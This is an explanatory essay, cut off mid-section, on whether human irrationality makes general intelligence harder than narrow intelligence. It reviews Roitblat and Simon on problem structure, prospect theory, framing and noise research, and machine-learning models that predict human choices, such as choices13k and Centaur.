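# Whether human irrationality and social unpredictability make general intelligence harder than narrow intelligence

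## What does the claim say, and what would make it true?

Narrow intelligence is competence at one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or filtering spam. General intelligence is competence across the wide range of tasks people do, including tasks that nobody prepared the system for. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2024) gives a chess program as an example of narrow intelligence because it can neither see nor do algebra. He describes artificial general intelligence as a single system that does most or all of the narrow tasks in a coordinated way. Breadth is a matter of degree, so many systems fall between the two.

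Computers overtook the best human chess players in the 1990s, and people still argue over whether any machine has general intelligence. A common explanation for the delay is that chess follows fixed rules, whereas a generally intelligent system has to cope with human beings, who act on emotion and make irrational choices. Written out as premises and a conclusion, the explanation runs like this:

1. General intelligence includes tasks whose outcome depends on what other people do.
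2. Emotion shapes what people do, and people often choose irrationally.
3. Emotional and irrational behaviour is harder to predict than a system that follows rules.
4. Success at tasks that depend on people requires predicting what they will do.
5. Therefore general intelligence is harder to achieve than narrow intelligence.

The conclusion alone is easy to support, because general intelligence includes chess along with everything else and so would be at least as hard as chess even if everyone were perfectly rational. The argument attributes the extra difficulty to people, specifically to their irrationality. That explanation is the part worth testing, and it rests mostly on two claims, that irrational behaviour is hard to predict and that success requires predicting it.

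### Roitblat's contrast

The argument needs a contrast that the data scientist Herbert Roitblat draws in *AI Is No Match for the Quirks of Human Intelligence*, a 2021 essay for the MIT Press. He complains that intelligence testing and computer science have concentrated on problems with a clear goal and a set number of possible solutions, while people are "creative, irrational, and inconsistent".

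Roitblat regards irrationality as part of how human intelligence works. In his view, the quick, automatic thinking that makes people jump to conclusions may also let them learn from a handful of examples, and he suspects it will be hard to reproduce in a computer. His claim is about how a machine must work internally. He never says that a machine must forecast irrational people, so the argument's premises about prediction go beyond what he wrote there.

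Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that chess was easy because it is a well-structured problem. Such a problem has a definite test for a solution, a space of possible states from the start to the goal, and a known set of moves between them. Chess also involves no hidden information and no chance, and the physical pieces don't matter, so two programs can play an entire game in symbols. An ill-structured problem lacks some or all of these features. For example, nobody can list all the permitted moves for combating climate change or be sure afterwards that a given step helped.

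Some of the problems Roitblat has in mind don't involve people. In one, two opposite corners, both red, are cut off a checkerboard, and the solver has to try to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes. The solver could try one arrangement after another, or could notice that every domino covers one red square and one black. Since 32 black squares and only 30 red ones are left, the task is impossible. Roitblat calls this an insight problem because the solver has to find a new way of looking at it before any progress shows. His case rests on problems that lack structure, and dealing with people is at most one example.

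Roitblat takes his definition of a well-structured problem from Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, who drew nearly the opposite conclusion from it. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, denied that there was any real boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and chess was one of his examples. A best move exists in principle, but no program can find it by calculating everything, so the program scores positions with a rough formula and learns from the opponent's replies how far off the formula was. Over a whole game, the player keeps redefining the problem. Simon concluded that chess is ill structured "in the large", and he saw no reason why AI would need fundamentally new techniques for such problems.

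Simon remarked on how modest the best chess programs of 1973 were. The rules were just as fixed then as now, so fixed rules can't fully explain why machines later got so good. Roitblat's explanation is that people did the hard part when they recast chess as a search through a tree of moves, which left the machine only the searching. Simon granted that much of the effort in solving a problem goes into structuring it. But neither position depends on whether the opponent is irrational.

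### Rational, irrational, unpredictable

Economists usually call a choice rational if it maximises expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the formula for an option's expected value as V(P) = Σ pᵢ · u(xᵢ), which multiplies the probability of each possible outcome, pᵢ, by how much the chooser values that outcome, u(xᵢ), and adds up the results. A bet with an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 has an expected value of €5, if only money counts. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the expected value drops to zero.

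Under the theory, people can value outcomes however they like, as long as their preferences are consistent. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions chooses as if maximising a sum of this kind. The person must be able to rank any two options, and the rankings must not form a cycle. No option may be infinitely better than another. Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, must not reverse the preference between them.

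Irrationality is a departure from some stated standard of this sort, and it pays to ask which standard. Roitblat's essay retells a famous experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease threatens 600 people. One treatment saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and otherwise saves nobody. On that wording 72% of participants chose the certain option. A second group read that under the certain option 400 people would die, which is the same thing, and only 22% chose it. Either treatment saves 200 people on average, so picking one or the other breaks no rule. The swing does, because the wording changes nothing about who lives. (Since two separate groups answered, the inconsistency shows up in the percentages and not in any one person.)

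Unpredictability, as distinct from irrationality, is the uncertainty about behaviour that remains after someone has used the available information as well as possible. Either can occur without the other. A shopper who always buys the second-cheapest wine, whatever the selection, is easy to predict but will fail some tests of consistent preference. If a diner tosses a coin to choose between two restaurants she likes equally, her choice is rational, but nobody can predict where she'll eat.

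A person can choose sensibly without being ideally rational. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon saw no evidence that people facing complicated choices carry out the calculations that economic theory ascribed to them. He proposed a theory based on the information and computing power people actually have, an approach he later named bounded rationality. One of his examples is a man selling a house who must accept or refuse each offer before he sees the next. The man decides that $15,000 is acceptable and sells to the first buyer who offers at least that much. In a 1956 follow-up paper, Simon called this satisficing, or settling for good enough. The seller may not get the best possible price, but anyone who knows his threshold can predict his answer to every offer.

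Chess players also settle for a good enough move instead of searching for the best one. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each side, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations, and that he could consider fewer than 100 by looking for a clearly winning position rather than the best one. The limits that make human choice fall short of the ideal therefore apply in chess too, so it is wrong to treat games as purely calculated and all other human behavior as muddled.

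### What "harder" could mean

A task can be harder in the sense that the best possible score is lower for everyone. Suppose a woman picks option A 70% of the time and option B otherwise, at random, and nothing in her mood, history or surroundings helps predict the next pick. A predictor who guesses A a fraction q of the time will be right with probability 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q. This is highest when q is 1, so the best strategy is to guess A every time and be right 70% of the time. Guessing A only 70% of the time, to match her, lowers accuracy to 58%. A predictor might do better than 70% over a short run by luck, but no amount of intelligence will raise long-run accuracy above that.

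This limit is a noise ceiling, the best accuracy that any predictor could reach given the randomness in the behaviour itself. In *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) define the corresponding irreducible error as the expected error of an ideal rule that makes the best possible guess for every combination of measured features. They point out that 55% accuracy would be very good for predicting a stock's movement from its past returns, but very poor for predicting the Earth's movement from the masses and positions of the sun and planets. They therefore measure a model's completeness, which is the share of the gap between a naive guess's error and the irreducible error that the model closes. For the woman above, a coin-flipper errs 50% of the time and the ideal predictor 30%, so a model that errs 40% of the time is half complete.

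The ceiling on a model's predictive accuracy depends on its inputs. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) separates two causes of bad predictions: the model may miss a pattern in its inputs, or the inputs may not contain the information needed to predict the outcome. If people value the same lottery differently depending on how it is presented, no model given only the prizes and the odds can predict their valuations perfectly. Adding the presentation as an input may raise the ceiling, but a better formula for the original inputs would not.

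Estimating the ceiling on how well behavior can be predicted takes many observations of the same situation. With enough of them, a lookup table that stores the best guess for each situation predicts almost as well as the ideal rule. Laboratory experiments often provide this repetition, but most data from everyday life do not, as Liang notes. Claims about how unpredictable people are "in the real world" therefore usually lack the measurement needed to support them.

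A low ceiling on how well human behavior can be predicted limits human forecasters too, which is a problem for the argument about general intelligence. If a person and a machine see the same evidence, noise gives the person no advantage. The person may have an advantage when he sees more evidence, as when a negotiator hears hesitation in a voice and a program reads only the minutes of the meeting. That handicap can be serious, but giving the program audio might remove it.

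"Harder" can also mean that reaching human level takes more data, computation or time. Noise does increase the data needed. One observation is enough to learn the choice of someone who always chooses the same way, but estimating the 70% chooser's habit with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,100 observations. But a task can also require a great deal of computation without any noise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats Simon's remark that solving chess exactly would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Emotional behaviour might likewise be lawful and still take a great deal of data to learn, because it depends on so many things.

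In its strongest form, the claim is that machines cannot do the task, whatever resources they are given. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue this about human-level intelligence because, they say, nobody can model a complex system like the brain well enough to predict it. Evidence that human behavior is noisy, or that handling it takes a lot of resources, does not establish impossibility. People deal with one another despite both, so anyone arguing that machines never could has to identify something that people have and machines can never get.

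The popular argument makes most sense as a claim about how hard human behaviour is to learn. It would be true if irrationality made that behaviour harder to learn than the rule-governed systems machines have already mastered, and if success at a wide range of tasks depended on learning it. People tend to leave out a further condition that applies if the standard is human performance. Humans would need an easier way to gain the same knowledge, perhaps because they have the same emotions as the people they are learning about.

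### Breadth and people

Chess and running a business make a poor comparison because they differ both in breadth and in how much they involve people, and these two things can vary independently.

| | Other people matter little | Other people matter a great deal |
|---|---|---|
| **One task** | Chess | Predicting clicks on advertisements |
| **Many tasks** | Research across all of mathematics | Running a business |

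A chess player may face a human opponent, but the rules determine which moves that opponent can make. Clicks on advertisements come from human whim and distraction, yet predicting them is a narrow task, and a well-structured one by Roitblat's criteria, because the user either clicks or doesn't and the outcome is known quickly. Research across all of mathematics is very broad. It requires different methods in different fields and sometimes concepts that nobody has thought of, but the validity of a proof doesn't depend on how anyone feels about it. Someone running a business has to hire, negotiate, set prices and read contracts while customers and rivals react.

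If irrational people are what makes general intelligence hard, tasks that involve them should be harder for machines than other tasks in the same row of the table, where breadth is roughly constant. Predicting clicks should be harder than chess, and business harder than mathematics. If breadth is to blame, the broader task in each column should be harder. These comparisons are imperfect because the tasks also differ in feedback. A program can play itself at chess millions of times, while a business decision may take years to prove right or wrong, even if every customer is perfectly rational. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's stable-world principle, that algorithms do best where the future resembles the past, divides tasks in a way that matches neither the rows nor the columns.

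## Is irrational behaviour unpredictable?

The argument's third premise assumes that people get harder to predict when they stop choosing rationally. Some American Cold War strategists relied on the same link between rationality and predictability, and hoped that a calculus of rational choice would let them predict the enemy. Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, retells a story about the philosopher John Searle, who went to the Pentagon during the Vietnam War to try to talk a friend out of bombing the North. The friend drew two curves on a blackboard and said that the enemy would have to give up at the point where the curves crossed, assuming only that the enemy was rational. North Vietnam fought on until the American forces withdrew in 1973.

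The failed forecast doesn't show that the North Vietnamese were irrational. A forecaster who misjudges how badly people want to win will mispredict their behaviour even if they are perfectly consistent. Behavioural economists claim that departures from consistency follow patterns, so that people are "predictably irrational", a phrase of Dan Ariely's that Gigerenzer quotes.

### What the wording gives away

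Roitblat's own example of irrationality, the disease problem, is a good place to test this. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave each wording to about 150 students, and the share choosing the certain option fell from 72% with lives saved to 22% with deaths. Suppose a forecaster has to guess each student's choice without knowing which version the student read. Across both groups 53% took the gamble, so her best policy is to guess "gamble" every time and be right 53% of the time. If she learns the wording, she can guess the certain option for one group and the gamble for the other, and she will be right 75% of the time. The wording would be useless to her if the students were consistent. (A new sample would probably give her a somewhat lower score, since these same students' choices set her rule.)

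The same paper reports a mistake that is harder to excuse. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices at once. Offered a sure gain of $240 or a 25% chance of winning $1,000, 84% took the sure gain. Offered a sure loss of $750 or a 75% chance of losing $1,000, 87% took the gamble. Together, the two popular choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens, but only 3% of people picked it. When another 86 people saw the two packages already added up, all of them chose the better one. A forecaster who knew how the experimenters presented the problem could have predicted both the mistake and its disappearance.

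Professionals also violate the mixing condition that von Neumann and Morgenstern laid down, which implies that removing a payoff common to both options shouldn't reverse anyone's preference. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) gave 156 money managers two problems involving bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. In the first, 68% preferred a certain $25,000 to a bet that paid $25,000 if the index fell or rose by less than 30 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $75,000 if it rose by more. The second problem was the same except that neither option paid anything if the index fell or rose by less than 30 points, and 77% preferred the bet with the $75,000 prize. In all, 53% of the managers reversed their preference in this way.

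Many famous findings in psychology have failed to replicate. Gigerenzer mentions the claim that sorting words associated with old age makes people walk more slowly, which later experimenters couldn't reproduce. The disease problem has replicated much more reliably. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, tested thirteen psychological effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples, and framing was among the ten that replicated consistently. Results differed little between laboratory and online participants, or between those inside and outside the United States. Another objection was that readers might take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200", which would make the two versions different problems. Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, ran the experiment with more precise wording and still got the effect.

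The size of the effect is far less predictable than its direction. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, rewrote the problem as a decision about lifting COVID restrictions and put it to 1,000 Americans in the autumn of 2020. The gap between the lives-saved and deaths versions was about 5 percentage points, compared with 50 in the original, and could easily be chance. Respondents who knew somebody who had died of COVID showed a larger gap, around 20 points, which suggests that people don't become less susceptible when the disease is real and close to them, though there were too few of these respondents to be sure. Gaines had also changed the wording in a way that made it easier to see that the options were equal on average. His result was unusual among estimates made during 2020. Most of the eleven others he examined showed a clear effect, though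 none was as large as the original.

### A formula for the error

Prospect theory is Tversky and Kahneman's attempt to describe such patterns mathematically. It keeps the form of an expected-value calculation but changes the inputs. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually their current position, and losses count for more than gains of the same size. People also give small stated probabilities too much weight and moderate and large ones too little.

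The 1992 paper gives the value of gaining x dollars as

v(x) = x^α,

and the value of losing x dollars as

v(−x) = −λ · x^β.

For a bet with a single prize or a single loss, the weight on a stated probability p is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

with a separate constant, δ, in place of γ for losses. Tversky and Kahneman estimated these constants for 25 graduate students, each of whom sat through three one-hour sessions of choosing between bets and sure amounts of money. The median exponents α and β were both 0.88, so a second $100 adds slightly less value than the first. The median λ was 2.25, meaning that a loss weighs 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. The medians for γ and δ were 0.61 and 0.69.

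A 5% chance of winning $100 has an expected value of 0.05 × $100 = $5. A chooser with the median constants values it differently. Raising 0.05 and 0.95 to the power 0.61 gives 0.1608 and 0.9692. Their sum, 1.1300, raised to the power 1/0.61 is 1.2219. Dividing 0.1608 by 1.2219 gives a weight of 0.1316, so the chooser treats a 5% chance as if it were about 13%. The prize has a value of 100^0.88 = 57.54, so the bet has a value of 0.1316 × 57.54 = 7.57. A sure sum of 7.57^(1/0.88), or $9.98, has the same value. The chooser should therefore accept no less than about $10 for the bet, twice its expected value.

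The students' median answer for this bet was $14, so the formula gets the direction right but doesn't go far enough. It does better on the other bets with $100 at stake:

| Chance | Expected gain or loss | Gain: formula | Gain: median answer | Loss: formula | Loss: median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 | $10 | $14 | $8 | $8 |
| 25% | $25 | $25 | $25 | $25 | $23.50 |
| 50% | $50 | $37 | $36 | $41 | $42 |
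| 75% | $75 | $53 | $52 | $59 | $63 |
| 95% | $95 | $77 | $78 | $83 | $84 |

The median student would overpay for a small chance of a prize or to escape a small risk of loss, which may be why the same person can buy both lottery tickets and insurance. When the chance is large, the same student undervalues a probable gain and gambles to avoid a probable loss. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies. Someone who knew only whether a bet involved gains or losses, and whether the chance was small (10% or less) or large (50% or more), could have correctly guessed whether an answer would fall above or below the expected value between 78% and 88% of the time.

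Prospect theory also accounts for the switch in the disease problem. If the certain option has a value of 1 when outcomes are described as lives saved, the median constants give the gamble a value of 0.88, so the theory predicts that people will choose the certain option. When outcomes are described as deaths, the loss people assign to the gamble is only 0.81 times the loss they assign to the certain option, so the theory predicts that they will gamble. Tversky and Kahneman estimated these constants from choices about money, so the exact figures mean little for choices about lives, but the theory predicts the right preference in both cases.

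The fit is worse for bets that mix gains with losses. With the median constants, a person should demand a possible win of about $274 to accept an even chance of losing $100, but the students' median answer was $202.

Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put 17 questions from Kahneman and Tversky's first prospect theory paper (1979) to 4,098 people in 19 countries. Pooled across countries, 94% of the results replicated, though most effects were smaller than in 1979. They also looked at pairs of related choices by the same person. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, could account for about 44% of these pairs and prospect theory for 91%. The 91% figure makes prospect theory look somewhat better than it is, because the theory also allows the pairs that fit expected utility theory and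 so is compatible with more of the possible answers.

Gigerenzer raises the related objection that a model with several adjustable constants can fit choices people have already made without predicting their next ones. He cites a 2014 review by economists of fifty years of evidence on utility functions, including prospect theory's value function, which put their power to predict new data in the "poor-to-nonexistent range". The objection applies to the table above, since the constants and the answers come from the same students. But it concerns only one family of formulas, not how well other models could predict the same choices. Researchers have since tested machine-learned models of risky choice on data held back from training.

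### Where the rational player can't be predicted

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show a coin, heads or tails up. One player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose Anna wants a mismatch and shows heads with probability p. An opponent who knows p can win with a probability equal to the larger of p and 1 − p by always showing the face she favours. Anna can limit his chance of winning to one half only by setting p at one half and making each choice independent of everything that came before. The same is true for him, so the game's equilibrium, a set of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone, is for both to choose as if tossing a fair coin. Forecasts of a perfect player's choices can therefore be right only 50% of the time on average, which is their noise ceiling.

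People are bad at choosing randomly between heads and tails. They tend to switch too often, because a long run of one face doesn't look random to them. Suppose Anna shows heads exactly half the time but switches after 60% of her turns. An opponent who always guesses heads wins half the rounds, but one who always guesses that she'll switch wins 60%. Anna's failure to play rationally makes her easier to predict.

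David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, built a machine in the early 1950s that exploited this weakness, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a simpler one there. Shannon's machine distinguished eight situations by whether the player had won or lost the round before last, whether she had then kept or changed her choice, and whether she had won or lost the last round. For each situation, it stored what the player had done the last two times it arose. If she had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted she would do it again. Otherwise it played at random. Hagelbarger's machine won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds against human players, or 53.3%. This edge is small, but it is more than six standard errors above one half, so luck is a very poor explanation. When the two machines played each other, Shannon's won by about 55 to 45.

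Shannon's machine could exploit a player's habits only until she worked out its rule, because she could then use the rule to beat it. In any given situation, she would repeat herself until the machine began to predict it, and then do the opposite. From then on she could alternate between rounds she was certain to win and rounds with even odds, and win 75% overall.

The game is a special case because the players' interests are completely opposed. Two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road, by contrast, both benefit from being predictable. But the game still shows that rational behaviour is not always predictable, since the most rational player is as unpredictable as the rules allow.

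### Anger and fear

Experiments suggest that anger pushes people's choices in a particular direction, rather than scrambling them as the popular argument implies when it groups emotion with irrationality. In 2001 the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner measured how fearful and how angry people generally were, and gave them the disease problem. Fearful people leaned towards the certain programme and angry people towards the gamble. Fear was also associated with more pessimistic estimates of risk, and anger with more optimistic ones. Lerner and Keltner found the same contrast when they provoked the emotions in the laboratory, which makes it less likely that some other difference between fearful and angry people explained the result.

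Lerner and other colleagues later ran an experiment on 973 Americans after the September 11 attacks, provoking fear in some and anger in others. The frightened participants gave higher estimates of risk and planned more precautions than the angry ones. A prediction that any strong emotion makes people reckless would have been wrong about the frightened participants.

These effects are modest. In 2020 Wake, Wormwood and Satpute pooled 136 results on fear, from 68 samples and about 9,500 people, and found an average correlation of 0.22 between fear and caution. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in caution that is associated with fear, about 5%. If you picked one frightened and one calm person at random, the frightened one would be more cautious about 62 times in 100. The results also varied widely between studies. Emotion can therefore help a forecaster predict behaviour,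 but it is a weak predictor on its own. A forecaster who can't observe it will see some extra scatter in people's choices, of the kind Liang attributes to missing inputs.

### Patterns that shrink on inspection

Economists and psychologists still disagree about loss aversion, the tendency that λ measures. David Gal and Derek Rucker argued in 2018 that the evidence doesn't support a general rule that losses weigh more than gains. Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart had already shown that an experimenter can remove or reverse loss aversion by changing the ranges of possible gains and losses. They offered people even chances of winning one sum or losing another. People looked loss averse in the usual way when the possible gains ran up to twice the largest possible loss. The effect disappeared when gains and losses covered the same range, and it reversed when losses covered the wider range. People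 seem to have judged each sum partly by how it ranked among the others on offer.

On the other side, Alexander Brown and three fellow economists pooled 607 published estimates of λ and found an average of about 1.96, not far below the 1992 estimate of 2.25. Even a sound average can be a bad guide to a new situation, though, if λ depends on which other bets the person has recently seen. Walasek and Stewart's result is itself a regularity that a forecaster could use, but she would need to know more about the person's surroundings than the original formula requires.

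Nudges pose a bigger problem for the claim that biases are predictable. A nudge changes how a choice is presented, for example by making one option the default, without changing the options or their prices. If biases are predictable, policymakers should be able to use them to steer people. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies and reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, though they warned that journals' preference for positive results had probably inflated it. Maximilian Maier and colleagues replied in the same journal with a stronger correction for unpublished failures, which reduced the average to 0.04, with an interval that reached zero. With an effect of 0.43, a randomly chosen person who got the nudge would score higher on the desired behaviour than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 62% of the time. With an effect of 0.04, that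 falls to 51%, compared with 50% if nudges had no effect.

Neither average describes any particular nudge, and the collection combined defaults, reminders, labels and many other kinds. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos had better evidence on what happens in practice, because they obtained all the trials run by two large American nudge units, including unpublished ones. Those nudges raised take-up of the desired behaviour by 1.4 percentage points on average, against 8.7 points for nudges in academic journals. So people do respond in roughly the expected direction, but a forecast based on the published literature would have greatly overestimated the size of the response, partly because of selective publication.

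### The same person on another day

Most of these results describe groups. One of the 25 students in the 1992 experiment gave risk-seeking answers to only 16% of the long-shot bets on gains, while most of the others did so for more than 80%. Tversky and Kahneman had already cautioned in 1981 that their curves don't fit everyone. It is also hard to tell in advance who the exceptions will be. Ruggeri and colleagues tested characteristics such as age, sex and income and found none that consistently predicted people's choices.

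A forecaster could only partly get around this by watching each person for a while, because people's answers change from day to day. Tversky and Kahneman gave the students six of the bets again a few days later, and the correlation between the two sets of answers averaged 0.55. On the usual reading, about 55% of the variation among students in what they would accept for a given bet reflected lasting differences between them, and the other 45% was specific to the day. Even a forecaster who knew every student's lasting tastes perfectly could then expect a correlation of no more than √0.55, or 0.74, between her predictions and one day's answers. This limit applies to the differences between people on a single bet. Much of the variation in the answers as a whole came from differences between the bets, which the formula already captures.

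In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variability in judgments of the same problem, and distinguish it from bias, the average error. The mean squared error equals the square of the bias plus the square of the noise (measured as a standard deviation). If appraisers overvalue a house by $30,000 on average, and their valuations have a standard deviation of $40,000, the root-mean-square error is √(30,000² + 40,000²), or $50,000. Removing the bias would reduce this to $40,000.

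Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein take their examples from professionals whose employers expected them to agree. Executives at an insurance company guessed that two underwriters pricing the same risk would typically differ by about 10%, but the actual figure was 55%. Much of that disagreement is bad for customers but can still be predicted. An underwriter who always quotes high is predictable once you know who she is, and so is one who is always harsh on a certain type of client. Occasion noise, the difference between one person's judgments of the same case at different times, can't be predicted this way. In one study, software developers estimated how long the same task would take on two separate days, and their two estimates differed by 71% on average. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein nevertheless concluded that occasion noise isn't the largest source of disagreement, since people's judgments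 usually differ more from other people's than from their own on another occasion.

Framing effects and distorted probabilities are patterns, and they make behaviour easier to predict for anyone who knows about them. Stable quirks are patterns too, though a forecaster has to learn them one person at a time. The remaining day-to-day variation in one person's answers is random to the forecaster, although some of it may come from tiredness or mood that she could in principle observe. Rational people also vary in this way, since anyone who likes two options equally may choose one on Monday and the other on Thursday.

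## Can machine learning predict human choices?

Gigerenzer doubts that formulas like prospect theory's can predict new choices. Testing this requires data that wasn't used to fit the formulas, and for decades psychologists had too little data to do it well. Influential papers on risky choice used a few dozen problems, and even the largest collection held fewer than 300. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues argued in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) that this scarcity was the main reason nobody could tell how much machine learning would improve on existing theories.

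### Thirteen thousand gambles

The same group collected choices13k, a set of about 13,000 problems in which online participants chose between two gambles. A simple problem might offer $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. At least 15 people answered each problem, five times each, and a randomly selected gamble determined their pay. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues analysed 9,831 of the problems, training neural networks on roughly 9,000 and testing them on the rest.

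Prospect theory fixes the shape of its curves in advance and leaves only a few constants to estimate. Peterson and colleagues let the networks find the shapes. In the prospect-theory version, the value of gamble A is

V(A) = Σ π(pᵢ) · u(xᵢ),

where u can be any smooth curve for payoffs and π any smooth curve for probabilities. The chance that a person picks A over B is then

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−η(V(A) − V(B)))).

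If the two gambles have equal value, this gives one half. The constant η measures how consistently people take the gamble they value more, so the model allows for noise as well as bias. Setting π(p) = p turns the model into expected utility theory with a payoff curve learned from data. An unconstrained network instead received all the payoffs and probabilities of both gambles and could combine them in any way.

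| Model | What it learns from the data | Problems where it predicted the majority's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | A curve for payoffs | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | Curves for payoffs and probabilities | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | Two curves of each kind, and when to use which | 84.2% |
| Unconstrained network | Any rule that uses both gambles | 84.8% |

Expected utility theory obeys all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for rational choice. The unconstrained network doesn't have to, so it can represent people who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Because the test problems were new, this extra freedom would have lowered the network's score if it had only captured noise. It raised the score, so some of the irrationality was regular enough to learn. But allowing for every other pattern of choice added only 3.4 percentage points to expected utility's 81.4%.

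The largest single reduction in error came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble on offer, which neither expected utility nor prospect theory allows. Peterson and colleagues developed the mixture of theories as a simpler description of what the unconstrained network had learned. It has two payoff curves, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that shows loss aversion, and two probability curves, one that is a straight line and one that overweights small chances. Two small networks take both gambles as input and set the weight on each curve. When every outcome of one gamble beats every outcome of the other, the model instead uses a fixed probability that people will choose the worse one. The size of the largest and smallest payoffs and the spread between outcomes best predicted which payoff curve applied. This fits Walasek and Stewart's finding that whether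 people show loss aversion depends on the other sums on offer.

Theories written by people beat the networks when the training set had only as many problems as earlier experiments had used, but the networks did better as the training set grew. An expected-utility model with a learned payoff curve needed about a quarter of the data to overtake the classic versions. Psychologists may have kept their theories simple partly because they never had enough data to support complicated ones.

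An accuracy of 85% is better than it sounds, because nobody could have scored 100%. Suppose 55% of the population prefers gamble A, and 15 people answer once each. A majority of the 15 will pick A only about 65% of the time, so even a model given the true figure would be wrong on about one such problem in three. The score also measures how well a model predicts the majority's choice, which is easier than predicting each person's. A model can be right that 70% of people will take the sure money and still be wrong about three people in ten. When Peterson and colleagues adjusted their mixture model to individual participants, its mean squared error on each person's new decisions was 0.058, only slightly lower than the 0.063 for the best standard form of prospect theory.

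### Whose choices?

Online workers choosing between gambles for small payments may not choose the way other people do. *Dataset bias in machine learned theories of economic decisions* (TU Darmstadt, 2024) reported that some of the networks that best predicted the 2021 data failed to predict choices in smaller psychological experiments. The paper called this dataset bias, meaning that a model learns the peculiarities of the people and conditions in its training data along with general patterns of choice.

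The researchers traced much of the difference between the laboratory and online data to problems where one gamble was plainly better. On nearly all such problems, participants chose the better gamble 84% to 100% of the time in the laboratory data and 62% to 97% of the time in choices13k, the online dataset. A network trained on the laboratory data was typically off by about 7 percentage points on new laboratory problems and about 16 on the online ones. The researchers then assumed that 28% of the online participants had guessed at random and that the rest had chosen like the laboratory participants but less consistently. This cut the typical error from 16 points to 12 and closed more than half of the gap between the laboratory-trained network and one trained on the online data.

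So a network trained on choices13k had learned, among other things, how often online workers don't pay attention. Such behaviour is noisy, but the group's level of noise is stable, and two extra constants captured much of it. The finding counts more against the claim that such networks have discovered a general theory of human decision-making. Constantin Rothkopf, one of the Darmstadt researchers, warned that outperforming every human theorist on one set of gambles doesn't guarantee success on another set, let alone in predicting everyday decisions.

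### Centaur

Gambles are also a narrow subject. A model that predicted people in general would have to handle memory tests, learning tasks and games without being rebuilt for each one. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, tried to build such a model from Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that Meta had trained to predict text. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments.

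Binz and colleagues wrote out every participant's session as plain English. In one experiment, for example, a participant saw a small white triangle, pressed R, and learned that R was the correct category, and the transcript records these steps for every shape. Given the transcript up to each key press, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word or symbol. Training adjusts the model to give more probability to the key the person pressed, without scoring its predictions of the rest of the text. They left the original 70 billion numbers unchanged and trained a small set of additional ones, which took about five days on a single graphics processor.

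Centaur was better than cognitive models that psychologists had designed for specific experiments at predicting the choices of participants who were not in its training data. It also did well on some experiments that were not in the training data. One model could therefore predict choices in memory, learning, planning and decision-making tasks, whereas psychologists had usually needed a new model for each one.

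Critics object to what people infer from this success. A person can predict a clock without knowing how it works, and a model might predict people the same way. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether a model that reproduces behaviour shares the mechanisms behind it, and calls for careful checks of the training data before interpreting such results. A more specific criticism is that Centaur relies on shortcuts. People repeat themselves, so a model can predict another left key press after ten in a row without using any information about the task. Two pairs of researchers (Xie and Zhu; Liu and Ding) each tested Centaur on four experiments and reported in 2025 that it kept most of its accuracy when they cut the transcript down to the past choices or removed the instructions.

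### Stripping the transcripts

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, put the shortcut criticism to a broader test. They trained fourteen models of their own on Psych-101, from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, and then removed information from the transcripts a piece at a time. To measure the damage in eight of the models, they calculated

R = (ln k − loss with the stripped transcript) / (ln k − loss with the full transcript),

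where the loss measures prediction error and ln k is the loss from guessing evenly among k possible answers. R is 1 if the model loses nothing and 0 if it does no better than guessing.

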